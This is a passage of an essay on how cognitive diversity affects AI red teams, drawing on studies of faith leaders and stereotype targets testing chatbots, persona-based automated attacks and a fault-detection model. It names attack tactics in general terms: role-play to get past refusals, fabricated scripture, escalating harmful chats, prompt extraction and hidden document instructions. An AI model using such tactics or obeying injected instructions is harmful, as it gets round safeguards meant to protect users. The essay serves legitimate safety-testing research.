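# Cognitive Diversity in Red-Teaming: Hazard Coverage and Conflicting Risk Framings

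## Red-teaming, cognitive diversity and representational gaps

Red-teaming is the practice of probing a system to find harmful or unsafe behaviour before others encounter it. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, while a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security adopted the practice of thinking like an adversary, and developers of generative AI now use the term for a range of loosely related tests. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six public exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude. They found no consensus on what such an exercise should cover, which threats it should assume, or how to judge whether it had succeeded.

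Because so little is settled in advance, what a red team finds depends heavily on who does the testing. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that could lead to harm, and people mostly notice the hazards that their work has taught them to look for. Organisers therefore have a reason to want cognitive diversity in a red team, meaning differences in members' knowledge, assumptions and approaches to problems. Demographic difference is at most a rough proxy for it. Organisers hope that a mixed team will widen hazard coverage, which is the share of the hazards present that the team finds, but they worry about fragmentation, where members' pictures of the risk conflict so that nobody can compare, combine or rank their findings.

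The six exercises give the hope some support. Feffer and colleagues report that crowdsourced testers with limited time stayed with risk areas where harmful outputs were easy to produce, while subject experts chose other risks and explored them in more detail. But the experts also had more time, and some had versions of the model without its guardrails, so these cases don't show whether the difference came from the testers themselves or from their time and access. No controlled study seems to have varied the cognitive diversity of human teams red-teaming AI and measured both coverage and agreement. The theory comes from research on other kinds of teams, mostly in product development, science and psychology experiments, and applies to red-teaming by analogy.

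### A security engineer and a pharmacist

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a chatbot that answers the public's questions about medicines and asks a security engineer and a pharmacist to red-team it for a week. Both are competent and want the chatbot to be safe.

| | Security engineer | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| The system | A language model with hidden instructions, content filters and a link to a drug database | A source of advice that people use instead of the leaflet or the pharmacy counter |
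| The harm | The chatbot does something its operator has forbidden, such as revealing another user's questions | Someone takes the wrong dose, mixes two medicines that interact, or puts off seeing a doctor |
| The adversary | A skilled attacker who will try hundreds of variations | Nobody: the person asking is tired and worried and may have misspelled the drug |
| A successful test | A repeatable way round a safeguard | An ordinary question whose answer could hurt a patient who followed it |

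Each column is one member's risk framing: their view of the problem's goals and causes, the evidence that matters and the actions that are acceptable. Each framing also contains a threat model, which states who or what could cause harm, by what route, to whom and under which assumptions, though the pharmacist's threat model includes no malicious actor.

The pharmacist and the engineer have three transcripts to discuss. In the first, the chatbot gives a maximum painkiller dose that is right for most adults but too high for someone with liver disease. The pharmacist marks it as severe, while the engineer would not have logged it because no safeguard failed. In the second, the engineer gets the chatbot to print its hidden instructions, and the pharmacist cannot see how this would harm a patient. In the third, an elaborate role-play makes the chatbot drop its warning about mixing two drugs. Both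 log it, but the engineer rates it high because anyone could repeat it, and the pharmacist rates it low because no patient would write such a prompt. A spreadsheet with a single "severity" column would hide these disagreements and the reasons for them.

### How training turns into a gap

The standard account of this problem comes from Cronin and Weingart (2007), *Representational gaps, information processing, and conflict in functionally diverse teams*, which is about teams whose members come from different professional functions. It rests on the idea of a problem representation, which Wudaru and Prencipe (2026), in *Bridging representational gaps through identification*, describe as a person's cognitive map of a task: its goals, the possible solutions, the actions that lead to those solutions, and the causal chain that connects them. People draw this map from experience and expertise, so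 an engineer who has spent years watching deliberate intrusions will include an intruder, while a pharmacist who has spent years catching accidental prescription errors will include an honest mistake.

When two such maps are incompatible, the team has a representational gap. The members then work on what Cronin and Weingart call "essentially incompatible problems", and conflict follows because work that advances one member's problem may not help with the other's, or may hinder it. According to Wanjiru (2020), in *Bridging Representational Gaps in Functionally Diverse Teams*, the 2007 article describes a gap as large when one member sees a cost problem and another sees a sales problem, and as small when members read the same data differently. In red-teaming, a disagreement over whether a test is about security or patient safety would be a large gap, and a disagreement over whether three bad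 answers in two hundred is a lot would be a small one.

*Beyond Diversity and Homogeneity* narrows the term "representational gap" to fundamental incompatibilities in how team members conceive of the problem and its possible solutions. This sense suits red-teaming better than the wording Wanjiru quotes, "differences between team members' problem definitions", which on a loose reading gives every diverse team a gap. Much of the reason to include a pharmacist is that they picture the chatbot differently from the engineer, so that difference alone should not count as a gap.

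The engineer and the pharmacist may not notice that they define the problem differently. Drawing on earlier research, *The Effect of Problem Construction on Team Process and Creativity* suggests that most people probably define problems automatically, without being aware of it. In *Conflict across representational gaps*, Cronin and Weingart (2019) attribute the conflict to assumptions that a speaker makes and a listener does not, which lead them to argue over what a piece of information means and what it is worth. Common words make this worse. *Seven recommendations for scientists, universities, and funders to embrace interdisciplinarity* gives the example of "ethical data gathering", which has different connotations for a software developer and a clinician. In the chatbot team, "vulnerable" might cause similar confusion, since the engineer uses it to describe software and the pharmacist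 uses it to describe a frail patient on nine medicines.

Wudaru and Prencipe argue that representational gaps often stay latent until frustration builds, and that members then blame each other's intentions or character. The pharmacist, for example, decides that the engineer is playing games, and the engineer decides that the pharmacist isn't really testing. The same article lists conditions that intensify these gaps: no history of working together, different knowledge domains, a new or complex problem, and time pressure. A one-week exercise with outside experts could easily meet all of them. Both this article and the 2007 one are theoretical, however, and are not laboratory tests of the idea.

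### Knowledge, values and representation

People easily confuse a representational gap with two more ordinary kinds of difference, which is a problem because each requires a different response.

Sometimes red-team members just know different things. A pharmacist knows that grapefruit juice interacts with certain medicines, while an engineer knows that text hidden in an uploaded document can redirect a language model. Either can explain this to the other in one sentence, but only if someone brings it up. Researchers use the term "information elaboration" for the fuller process of exchanging, discussing and integrating what members know.

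Members can also value outcomes differently. Suppose the engineer and the pharmacist agree that a leaked question and a wrong dose are both findings, but only one can be fixed before launch. The engineer would choose to protect privacy, and the pharmacist would choose to correct the dose. Both can state the trade-off they disagree about, and someone with authority can decide it.

In a representational gap, team members disagree about what the task is, and so about whether a given transcript is a finding at all. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal account of why this can go unnoticed. It distinguishes divergence, the distance between two people's judgments, from misalignment, the dissimilarity between the representations behind those judgments. If *S* is the claim "this chatbot is ready for release", the divergence between an engineer and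 a pharmacist is |*P*<sub>E</sub>(*S*) − *P*<sub>P</sub>(*S*)|, the absolute difference between the probabilities they assign to it. If both say 0.2, divergence is zero and they appear to agree, even though the engineer is thinking of leaked instructions and the pharmacist of liver damage. To measure misalignment, researchers usually ask each person how similar various pairs of items are and then correlate the two sets of answers.

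Oktar and colleagues give an example from astronomy. Early models that put the Earth at the centre and models that put the Sun there predicted very similar positions for the planets, but differed greatly about the underlying structure. Supporters of both also took the unchanging size of the stars as confirmation. More data did not help, because it did not discriminate between the models. Something similar could happen with the chatbot's usage logs. If ten thousand real conversations contained no role-play attacks, the pharmacist would take this as confirmation that such attacks don't matter, while the engineer would conclude that the attackers haven't arrived yet.

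Values and representations are harder to separate than these examples suggest, because Oktar and colleagues count moral commitments among the things a representation can include, and Wudaru and Prencipe include goals. One rule of thumb is to show both members the same transcript. If both call it a finding but rank it differently, they probably differ in values, or one of them lacks facts the other has. If one of them cannot see why it is a finding, they probably disagree about the task and lack a shared problem formulation, which is an agreed statement of what they are testing, for whom, against which harms, and what counts as a finding.

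### Generating possibilities and choosing among them

Studies of diverse teams have long produced inconsistent results. In *A Social-Cognitive Framework of Multidisciplinary Team Innovation*, Paletz and Schunn (2010) propose that this is partly due to a failure to separate divergent from convergent work. Divergent work generates possibilities, and a team does it well when its ideas are numerous, original and developed in detail. Convergent work narrows the possibilities to a single good output or a right answer. Most teams alternate between the two, sometimes within a day. On NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission, for example, scientists from several disciplines first drafted possible plans for the rover, then narrowed them down in a joint meeting with the engineers.

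Red-teaming includes both divergent and convergent tasks. Thinking up users, attacks and situations is divergent, while the convergent tasks are deciding which transcripts are findings, merging duplicates, ranking the findings and telling the developer what to fix first.

Diversity should help with the divergent part because members bring more knowledge and more past cases. Paletz and Schunn cite Kevin Dunbar's studies of microbiology laboratories, in which groups of mixed background solved problems more successfully than uniform ones, apparently because they had a wider range of analogies. Disagreement can also help, since a dissenter prompts others to search more thoroughly. But members have to share what they know, and Resick et al. (2014) note that functionally diverse teams are the least likely to share unique information, although they stand to gain the most from it. Red-teaming may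 partly avoid this problem, because the engineer and the pharmacist can test without speaking to each other and still produce a longer combined list than either would have produced alone.

In convergent work, selecting well requires members to weigh constraints and trade-offs against a common picture of the task (a "shared mental model" in psychology). Paletz and Schunn expect differences in expertise to make that picture harder to build. One of their cases is a group studying science and engineering education. Its leader expected the data analyst to use new graphical tools, a computer modeller expected the analyst to create new ones, and the analyst planned to use familiar software. Nobody raised the mismatch, the work broke down, and the analyst left. Paletz and Schunn also cite a 2003 meta-analysis by Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart, mostly of convergent tasks, in which both disagreement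 about the work and personal conflict were associated with worse performance.

An example with invented numbers shows how a more diverse team can find more hazards while agreeing on fewer. Suppose the chatbot has 40 hazards. Two security engineers find 12 each, 9 of them the same, so together they find 12 + 12 − 9 = 15, or 37.5%, and they accept each other's findings. If the pharmacist replaces one engineer and finds 10 hazards, only 2 of which the remaining engineer also found, the combined list grows to 12 + 10 − 2 = 20, or 50%. But the engineer accepts only 3 of the pharmacist's 8 separate findings as hazards, and the pharmacist accepts 4 of the engineer's 10. Coverage has risen by a third, but the number of hazards both accept has fallen from 15 to 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. The total of 40 is also a simplification, because nobody can count the hazards without first deciding what counts as one.

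Some experimental evidence supports this pattern, though it does not come from red-teaming. Chen, Presslee and Yang (2025), in *The Effect of Functional Diversity on Team Creativity*, put engineering and business students into 40 pairs, some from the same school and some mixed. Each pair had 20 minutes on a video call to propose a creative use for an empty university space. Panels of doctoral students and experienced professionals rated the mixed pairs' proposals as more unique but less useful, and the two effects cancelled out in overall creativity. This closely matches the theory, but the task was short and the students had to agree on one proposal. A red team can submit everything it finds, so failing to converge may cause difficulties only later, for whoever must act on the list.

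Chen and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Lu and colleagues, which found that educational diversity made teams' idea generation more flexible but less fluent. If that holds for red teams, a mixed team might report fewer findings of more kinds and would look worse on a raw count. It might also look worse on attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour, because that metric doesn't measure how many different hazards the attempts exposed.

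Paletz and Schunn intend their framework mainly for long-term science and engineering teams. They cite a study in which culturally diverse teams began with a weaker team orientation than uniform ones but had caught up by the fourth month. A red team that disbands after a week doesn't have that time to catch up, so its convergent penalty should, if anything, be larger than in the teams the framework was built on.

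The hypothesis is that adding members with different risk framings helps a red team find more kinds of hazard but, unless the members share a problem formulation, makes it harder for them to agree on which findings count and how much. Either part could be wrong, since mixed teams might find no more kinds of hazard than uniform teams given the same hours and access, or might sort and rank their findings just as easily.

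## Choosing who joins the red team

An organiser might add someone to a red team because of what they know about the field in which people will use the system (domain expertise), or because they are good at making software misbehave (adversarial skill). Other candidates have been on the receiving end of the harm in question (lived experience), or expect harm to arrive by a route that nobody else on the team has considered (a different threat model). For the medicines chatbot, the candidates might look like this:

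| Ground | Candidate | Hazards the candidate should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise | A hospital pharmacist | Answers that are right for most patients and dangerous for some |
| Adversarial skill | A security engineer | Repeatable ways round a safeguard, and leaks of other users' questions |
| Lived experience | A patient with chronic pain whom doctors have treated as a drug-seeker | Replies that treat an honest request for pain relief as suspicious |
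| A different threat model | A caseworker for victims of domestic abuse | Help for someone who wants to sedate or control a partner |

People can fit more than one row, and a job title is a poor guide to someone's threat model. A pharmacist who has spent ten years investigating prescription fraud may picture the same clever attacker as the engineer, and would then add facts to the team but little new framing. Asking candidates to write down how the chatbot could hurt someone would probably reveal more about their threat models than their CVs would.

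The case for domain expertise looks strongest in medicine. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which medical professionals helped red-team healthcare systems and identified critical clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. This comparison is useful to an organiser, but the paper covers it in one sentence, with no count of the risks and nothing on what the clinicians themselves overlooked. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared also suggest that expertise helps, but the experts had extra time and access, which makes the effect of their expertise harder to isolate. Most of the more detailed evidence comes from exercises with only one kind of tester.

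### Faith leaders testing ChatGPT

For *Red teaming with faith leaders*, Lutz and Weyl (2026) invited 11 faith leaders from the Seattle area to spend a day at Microsoft Research testing GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Four were Jewish, four Christian and three Muslim. Lutz and Weyl reasoned that many people in distress turn to a rabbi, priest or imam before they turn to a psychologist, and that some now take the same questions to a chatbot.

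After a short lecture on language models and red-teaming, participants discussed their hopes and fears and turned them into scenarios. They first wrote prompts alone, then formed three multifaith teams. Each team took one scenario at a time. Every member tried different prompts, and the team logged outputs and reactions in a spreadsheet. By the end of the day, participants had tried 738 prompts across 126 scenarios.

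The organisers' starting framework, taken from security practice, divided users into benign (a child writing a book report) and malicious (someone planning a shooting). The faith leaders objected that people have mixed intentions. Their scenarios came to vary by whether the user was sincere, whether the user belonged to the religious community, and whether the consequences would affect one person or spread to a family or congregation. The scenarios could therefore include a sincere believer preparing for the apocalypse and an abuser looking for religious authority to control a partner. The faith leaders also considered outside attackers. One participant's congregation had lived through a shooting, which the participant linked partly to the prominence of their house of worship in Google's search results.

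This is good evidence that a different threat model changes what a team tests. The findings also differed in kind. Lutz and Weyl sorted them into seven weaknesses in ChatGPT's behaviour and six harms that could follow. ChatGPT readily accepted invented prophets and scriptures. It asked follow-up questions but, participants said, never referred anyone to a faith leader or a community. It also offered to pray for a priest and then refused to pray for a rabbi on the same team.

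The priest and the rabbi could each have tested alone for a long time without noticing that inconsistency, so it is the workshop's best argument for a mixed team. But it is based on a single pair of replies, and Lutz and Weyl attribute the difference to randomness in the model's output. A developer would want to repeat both requests many times before deciding what to fix.

The faith leaders covered their own field unevenly. They recorded 42 tests of theological and historical accuracy, but only three about planning an attack on a place of worship and two about religious psychosis, such as a user believing he is a prophet. Experts who choose their own scenarios may spend most of the day on the questions they answer every week, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones.

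The workshop had no comparison group. Psychologists, security engineers and members of the public weren't given the same model and the same amount of time, so the results can't show which of the 11 participants' findings other testers would have missed. For example, a secular tester could well have noticed that ChatGPT agrees with whatever a user makes up.

Lutz and Weyl compared the faith leaders' concerns with a standard set of automated scorers. They took representative prompts from the workshop, wrote versions for the other faiths where that made sense, and ran 671 of them on an older model, GPT-4o. Microsoft's content-safety scorers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm gave only 89 of the responses (13%) a score above zero. The responses that scored zero included those to a prompt about running up credit-card debt to prepare for the rapture and to one from a user who heard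 Jesus's voice and rejected the suggestion of mental illness.

Those two cases are convincing, but the 13% figure is less so. Many of the prompts were ordinary questions about theology, for which zero is the right score. The audit also tests software that Microsoft built to detect four kinds of content, which is a much weaker comparison than a second human team. Participants' expertise also helped identify a score that was too high. A response about matam, a Shia mourning ritual, scored 2 out of 6 for violence and self-harm, although a participant had called it fairly balanced.

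Lutz and Weyl then wrote four scorers based on the workshop's concerns. One checked for "agnostic support", meaning comfort or advice that ignores the user's religion, and found that only 46.9% of responses acknowledged the user's faith. Whether the other responses are hazards depends on who judges them. Lutz and Weyl describe psychology as individualistic and value-neutral. In their example, a psychologist may treat infidelity descriptively, while a faith leader assigns it moral weight and works towards reconciliation. A red team that recruited both would probably find more hazards, but would then have to argue over whether a neutral reply about an affair is a failure or the right response. Requiring "domain expertise" therefore doesn't settle which expert to invite, even for a topic as specific as emotional support.

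### People who have lived with the harm

Lived experience could help a red-teamer think of prompts that an outsider would not, and recognise harm in a reply that looks harmless to others. The study by Kim and colleagues touches on both.

The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and the stereotype that their graduates are less able affects hiring, friendships and marriage. This stereotype is a useful test case because outsiders can easily mistake it for a fair judgment of merit. The researchers asked applicants to describe times when it had caused them discomfort, so they selected for experience of the stereotype as well as membership of the group.

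Each participant had 20 minutes of training and a card of sample strategies, then 45 minutes to get a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, to produce harmful stereotypes about regional universities. They rated 52 of their 82 attempts successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to judge. They drew heavily on their own lives when writing prompts. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and wrote a scenario about how such a parent might talk once the tutor had left.

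Kim and colleagues sorted the chatbots' harmful behaviour into seven types. The most common, with 35 instances, was an unstated assumption that regional universities or their students are inferior. In another 27 instances, a chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Participants consistently considered it harmful when a chatbot took discrimination for granted and advised them to overcome it personally. Some replies were openly abusive, but a content filter or a hurried outsider could easily miss the subtler ones.

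Participants were sure that their background mattered. One compared it to a developer's technical vocabulary, which you need to ask the deeper questions. They may be right, but no outsiders attempted the task. Kim and colleagues call for research that directly compares in-group and out-group testers.

This is harder to settle because the study's participants judged whether their own attempts succeeded. Those with greater "bias detection sensitivity" recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.488), but they could have been better at provoking bias or readier to call a given reply biased. Either would produce this correlation. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on stereotypes in which in-group members rated the same conversations as more harmful than out-group members did. That supports the claim that lived experience changes how people recognize bias, but leaves open whether it helps them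 write better prompts.

The harms to participants are clearer than the benefits. Kim and colleagues measured participants' psychological state before and after the task and report the changes as Cohen's *d* (the average change divided by the spread of changes between people). Distress rose by 1.08 and negative emotion by 0.996, both large effects. Awareness of stigma rose by 0.708, and participants' esteem for their own group fell by 0.470. Individual self-esteem and positive emotion did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants because their reactions were worrying. Some participants began to take the chatbot's output as society's real opinion of them.

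Never succeeding was also painful for one participant, who described the shame of repeatedly trying to get a chatbot to agree that he was inferior.

Even so, most participants viewed the experience positively and were willing to do it again, and 14 of them wanted more than 45 minutes. The researchers had already turned away seven applicants whose answers suggested a risk of trauma, so organisers who skip such screening should expect worse reactions. The study had no control condition, so we can't tell how much of the distress came from attacking one's own group and how much came from spending 45 minutes on hateful text of any kind. Lived experience is a reason to invite someone, but not a reason to assume that they will accept or that they must share their worst memories with the team. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours and argue that pay should reflect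 the emotional labour and expertise involved.

### How much adversarial skill to recruit

Neither group had trained as attackers, but both worked out how to attack. The faith leaders used familiar red-teaming tactics. They fabricated religious content to see whether ChatGPT would build on it, framed requests as role-play, and tried to overcome refusals by complaining that they were offensive. In the Korean study, most participants got stuck at first but improved markedly after getting their first harmful output. Role-play, which the strategy card suggested, was the most popular approach and succeeded in 26 of 37 attempts by participants' own ratings. Pushing an already harmful conversation further worked in all nine attempts.

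A novice can learn the basic tactics of persuasion in under an hour, but a pharmacist's knowledge takes years to acquire. If places are scarce, it makes more sense to recruit for knowledge and teach the tactics.

This argument covers only hazards that a person can reach by typing into a chat window, which is all either group tried. The medicines chatbot also has a link to a drug database, and someone has to check whether hidden instructions in a document could cause that link to be misused. Neither study provides evidence that an imam or an economics student would find such a flaw after a morning's training. The studies also don't show how much further a professional attacker would have got with the same chatbots, since no professional took part. The security engineer belongs on the team mainly because he looks for a different kind of hazard, and less because he is better at getting a chatbot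 to misbehave by typing to it.

### Whether demographic balance is enough

Demographic balance is easier to arrange than a mix of threat models because an organiser can see age and gender, but research on workplace teams gives little reason to expect it to help much. *Composition considerations for fluid teams*, a review of research on teams with changing membership, lists several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) for each characteristic. Their correlations with team performance are all close to zero, ranging from −0.06 to 0.04 for age diversity and from −0.06 to −0.01 for gender diversity.

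Job-relevant diversity is somewhat more closely linked to team innovation than background diversity is. *Fostering Creativity in Intercultural and Interdisciplinary Teams* cites a meta-analysis of 104 independent samples in which job-relevant diversity had an average correlation of 0.16 with team innovation, while the correlation for background diversity was slightly negative and not significant. A correlation of 0.16 corresponds to about 2.6% of the variation in innovation (0.16²). An older analysis of 1,222 research teams put the figure for diversity at 10%, using measures such as scientific recognition and publications, so estimates differ widely even within research and innovation.

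Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) set out to explain such differences in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, a meta-analysis that covers several disciplines, countries and languages. They criticized earlier work for often lumping together situations where diversity should help with those where it should hurt. According to Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive*, they found a very small positive effect overall, and Wallrich said the relationship was more positive in creative work and in research and development. Thinking up hazards is more like that kind of work than like a routine task.

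However, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues pooled 406 effects from 38,304 teams and found that demographic diversity was associated with more social categorisation, the habit of sorting teammates into "us" and "them". That could make a red team less willing to listen to a member whose findings look strange.

None of these analyses measured hazard coverage, and a near-zero average is weak evidence about whether someone with relevant knowledge would find a particular hazard. The Korean participants were useful because they had encountered the prejudice being tested, and a different mix of ages or genders would not have supplied that experience. A team of 30-year-olds has a much better reason to recruit a 60-year-old if she manages nine prescriptions than if they only hope she thinks differently.

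### Simulated people

If a language model could play the pharmacist, the patient and the caseworker, an organiser could avoid the recruitment and the distress. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, come closest to testing this. They started from RainbowPlus, an automated method in which a language model rewrites harmful requests to suit a chosen risk category and attack style, and sends the new versions to the model under test. They added a persona, a short description of the person supposedly asking.

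They wrote four personas by hand. Two were "red-teaming experts", a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and two were ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. They also had a language model invent personas during the process. For each request, the model proposed a new character, scored how well that character and the current one suited the request, and kept the better match. There were nine conditions in total, including RainbowPlus alone as a baseline and two that used invented personas without RainbowPlus's own rewriting rules. The targets were six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families.

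The main results, averaged over the six models, are below. GPT-4o judged which attacks succeeded. Prompt variety is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Condition | Attack success rate | Prompt variety |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| + historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| + political strategist | about 0.21 | 0.553 |
| + stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
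| + yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| + invented experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| + invented ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

Expert personas made attacks more successful, and the invented ones did so without making the prompts more alike. The two hand-written personas of ordinary users did slightly worse than no persona. An earlier version of the work, *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested only GPT-4o, and there both of those personas scored 0.13 against the baseline's 0.11. That small advantage disappeared when the team averaged results over more models, and the largest improvement shrank from 144% to 68%.

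Neither column measures hazard coverage. In 1,000 attempts, the historical revisionist would succeed about 257 times and the baseline 153 times. But the revisionist's method was to move requests into earlier historical periods, so all 104 extra successes could come from one weakness with one fix. A tester can also raise prompt variety by requesting the same forbidden thing in different words. If the team found that the model gave a wrong dose for a patient with liver disease, that one finding would barely change either number, even though the hazard was new to the team.

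The design also limits what the personas could discover. The starting requests came from HarmBench, an existing collection of harmful requests, and RainbowPlus works through predefined risk categories. The personas therefore mostly varied how to elicit harms that somebody had already named. Nobody had listed the problem with prayer that the faith leaders found, and a judge that looks for unsafe content might not have flagged either reply.

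Some of the simulated personas were not very convincing, either. Among the terms most typical of the mother's successful prompts were "1920s", "prohibition era" and "great depression". RainbowPlus already relied heavily on historical scenarios without personas, so the mother persona seems partly to have reworked an existing approach. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas can be stereotypical and fall far short of human expertise and experience.

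The researchers then gave an interactive version of their persona tool to 11 industry practitioners who test generative AI. The practitioners spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand, 10 using the fixed categories of RainbowTeaming (the predecessor of RainbowPlus), and 30 writing personas and editing the resulting prompts. All of them said the tool produced prompts they would not have thought of, even from personas based on themselves. But everyone did the sessions in the same order and the persona session was the longest, so practice or extra time could explain much of any improvement.

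Practitioners who edited the machine's prompts more tended to have more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer (−0.68). With only 11 people, both figures are very uncertain. If they hold up, people contribute by refining promising prompts, and writing more personas is no substitute. One practitioner remarked that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, a weakness that recruiting for lived experience is supposed to fix.

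Practitioners broadly agreed that the tool should not replace human red-teamers, though two saw it as a cheap alternative when none are available. A more promising use is to have the software produce variations of hazards that people find. Lutz and Weyl did something similar when they turned a scenario tested in one faith into versions for the others, and their audit cost less than $30. Personas may also spare people some discomfort. Practitioners writing as "I" were more reluctant to push towards harmful content than those writing about a fictional character. Using a character might have helped the Korean participants who felt guilty about voicing prejudices they did not hold, although nobody has measured whether it reduces distress.

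### Saying who took part

To judge a red team's results, readers need to know who was on the team, what they were asked to look for, and which version of the system they could access. "External experts" is not specific enough, because it could mean clergy or penetration testers, and a lack of findings about medication errors means something quite different for each group.

The two human studies show a workable level of detail for describing participants. Kim and colleagues list each participant's age, gender, occupation or subject, discomfort with the stereotype and chosen chatbot. Lutz and Weyl give denominations and roles and mention that two participants had once worked in technology. They also acknowledge that all their participants had used ChatGPT or something like it, so nobody represented people who refuse to use such tools. More careful recruiting among chatbot users would not fill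 that gap.

Too much disclosure can identify people. Lutz and Weyl withheld individual demographics and did not attribute quotations because all the participants came from one metropolitan area and the subject was sensitive. A developer with a small panel of abuse survivors would have even more reason to be careful. It could still publish why it chose them, how many hours they worked and how many findings came from each kind of tester, without naming anyone.

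## Estimating what a different kind of tester adds

An organiser with one place left on the chatbot's red team could give it to a pharmacist or to a second security engineer. Either would find hazards, but only those the first engineer would have missed add to the team's coverage. The number of these depends on how good the new tester is and how much the two testers' blind spots overlap. Software reliability researchers have a formula for this and have tried it on experimental data.

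### Blind spots that coincide

Suppose tester A misses hazard *i* with probability *a*(*i*), and tester B misses it with probability *b*(*i*). If they search independently, the chance that both miss it is *a*(*i*) × *b*(*i*). Averaging that product over all the hazards gives the pair's joint miss rate:

mean(*ab*) = mean(*a*) × mean(*b*) + cov(*a*, *b*)

The last term is the covariance, which is the deviation of *a*(*i*) from A's average, multiplied by the corresponding deviation for B and averaged over all hazards. It is positive if both testers tend to struggle with the same hazards, and negative if the hazards that are hard for one are easy for the other.

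If two testers each miss 30% of hazards, the pair will miss 9% (30% × 30%) only when the covariance is zero. For two testers of the same kind, *a* and *b* are identical, so the covariance is the variance of *a*, which is never negative. A second engineer therefore adds less than multiplication suggests, unless all hazards are equally hard for engineers. A hazard the first engineer missed was probably hard for engineers to find, so the second will probably miss it too.

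*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) derives this result for people looking for faults in a program. It adapts a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee that explained why separately written versions of the same software tend to fail on the same inputs. The paper also proves that if two As would do as well as two Bs, one of each will do better than either pair. If one uniform pair is better than the other, negative covariance guarantees only that the mixed pair beats the worse one.

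### Checkers and testers on a simulated railway

To illustrate the model, Littlewood and colleagues used an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and taught them the principles of signalling. They trained half to check code without running it and half to test what the program did. Each student examined two simulated programs, each with eight planted faults. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

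The two groups had very different blind spots. Testers missed one fault 94% of the time, while checkers missed it only 15% of the time. For another fault, the miss rates were 19% for testers and 78% for checkers. From such figures, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what share of the faults each kind of pair would miss:

| | Two checkers | Two testers | One of each | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
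| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | +0.0040 |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | −0.0381 |
| Both programs | 24.4% | 30.6% | 18.9% | −0.0168 |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, even though checkers were better than testers on average. The covariance was slightly positive on Program 1, so a mixed pair can be worthwhile even when its members' blind spots aren't opposite.

The students worked alone, so these pairs were hypothetical, and nobody observed a checker and a tester combining their lists or arguing about what counted as a fault. The experiment is still useful for red-teaming because the students came from similar backgrounds and differed mainly in the training and method the experimenters gave them, yet this difference was enough to change which faults they missed.

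Littlewood and colleagues also sorted the 16 faults into two classes. Testers were much better at finding the four that involved a labelling rule for train routes, and checkers were better at finding the other twelve. For a new program with equal numbers of each class, they estimated that two testers would miss 19.2% of faults and a mixed pair 19.4%. This estimate treats all faults in a class as equally hard, which they acknowledge makes uniform pairs look better than they are. Giving the classes equal weight but keeping the 16 individual miss rates produces 23.4% for two testers and 19.5% for the mixed pair, though a different set of faults could reverse that result.

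### A worked example with 100 hazards

The numbers in this example are invented. The medicines chatbot has 100 hazards, 50 security and 50 clinical. An engineer finds 60% of the security hazards and 10% of the clinical ones, while a pharmacist finds 10% of the security hazards and 60% of the clinical ones. Alone, each would find 35 hazards, 30 in their own field and 5 in the other. We assume that the two testers search independently, whether they are an engineer and a pharmacist or two engineers.

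| | Security hazards missed | Clinical hazards missed | Total missed | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 | 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| Engineer and pharmacist | 50 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18 | 50 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 18 | 36 | 64 |

The formula gives the same totals. Each tester misses 65% of hazards on average, so the joint miss rate would be 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225 if the covariance were zero. The two engineers' covariance of +0.0625 raises it to 0.485, and the mixed pair's covariance of −0.0625 lowers it to 0.36. The second engineer therefore adds 16.5 hazards to the first engineer's 35, and the pharmacist adds 29.

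The pharmacist's advantage depends heavily on the assumed numbers. The mixed pair would do no better than two engineers if the pharmacist found only 32% of the clinical hazards instead of 60%, or if about 69 of the 100 hazards were security hazards.

The result also depends on counting every hazard equally. The mixed pair finds 32 security hazards and the two engineers find 42, so an organiser who thinks a security hazard matters more than 2.25 times as much as a clinical one should choose the second engineer. Littlewood and colleagues instead weight each fault by how often it would make the program fail, and the formula still holds. A red team could weight hazards by severity in the same way, but the engineer and the pharmacist may disagree about the weights.

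The figure of 64 also assumes that the two testers search independently. If they talk while they work, the engineer might steer the pharmacist towards security and reduce the total. They might also find hazards that take both kinds of knowledge to spot, such as hidden text in an uploaded leaflet that makes the chatbot give the wrong dose.

The biggest practical difficulty is that nobody has these miss rates for a real chatbot. The railway experimenters could measure them because they had planted the faults and had dozens of people look for each one. A real red team has to estimate how many hazards there are.

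### When the group discards findings

So far, the pair has kept everything it found. Suppose instead that the two members meet, keep every finding they both made, and discard a share *d* of those only one made, perhaps because the other cannot see the harm.

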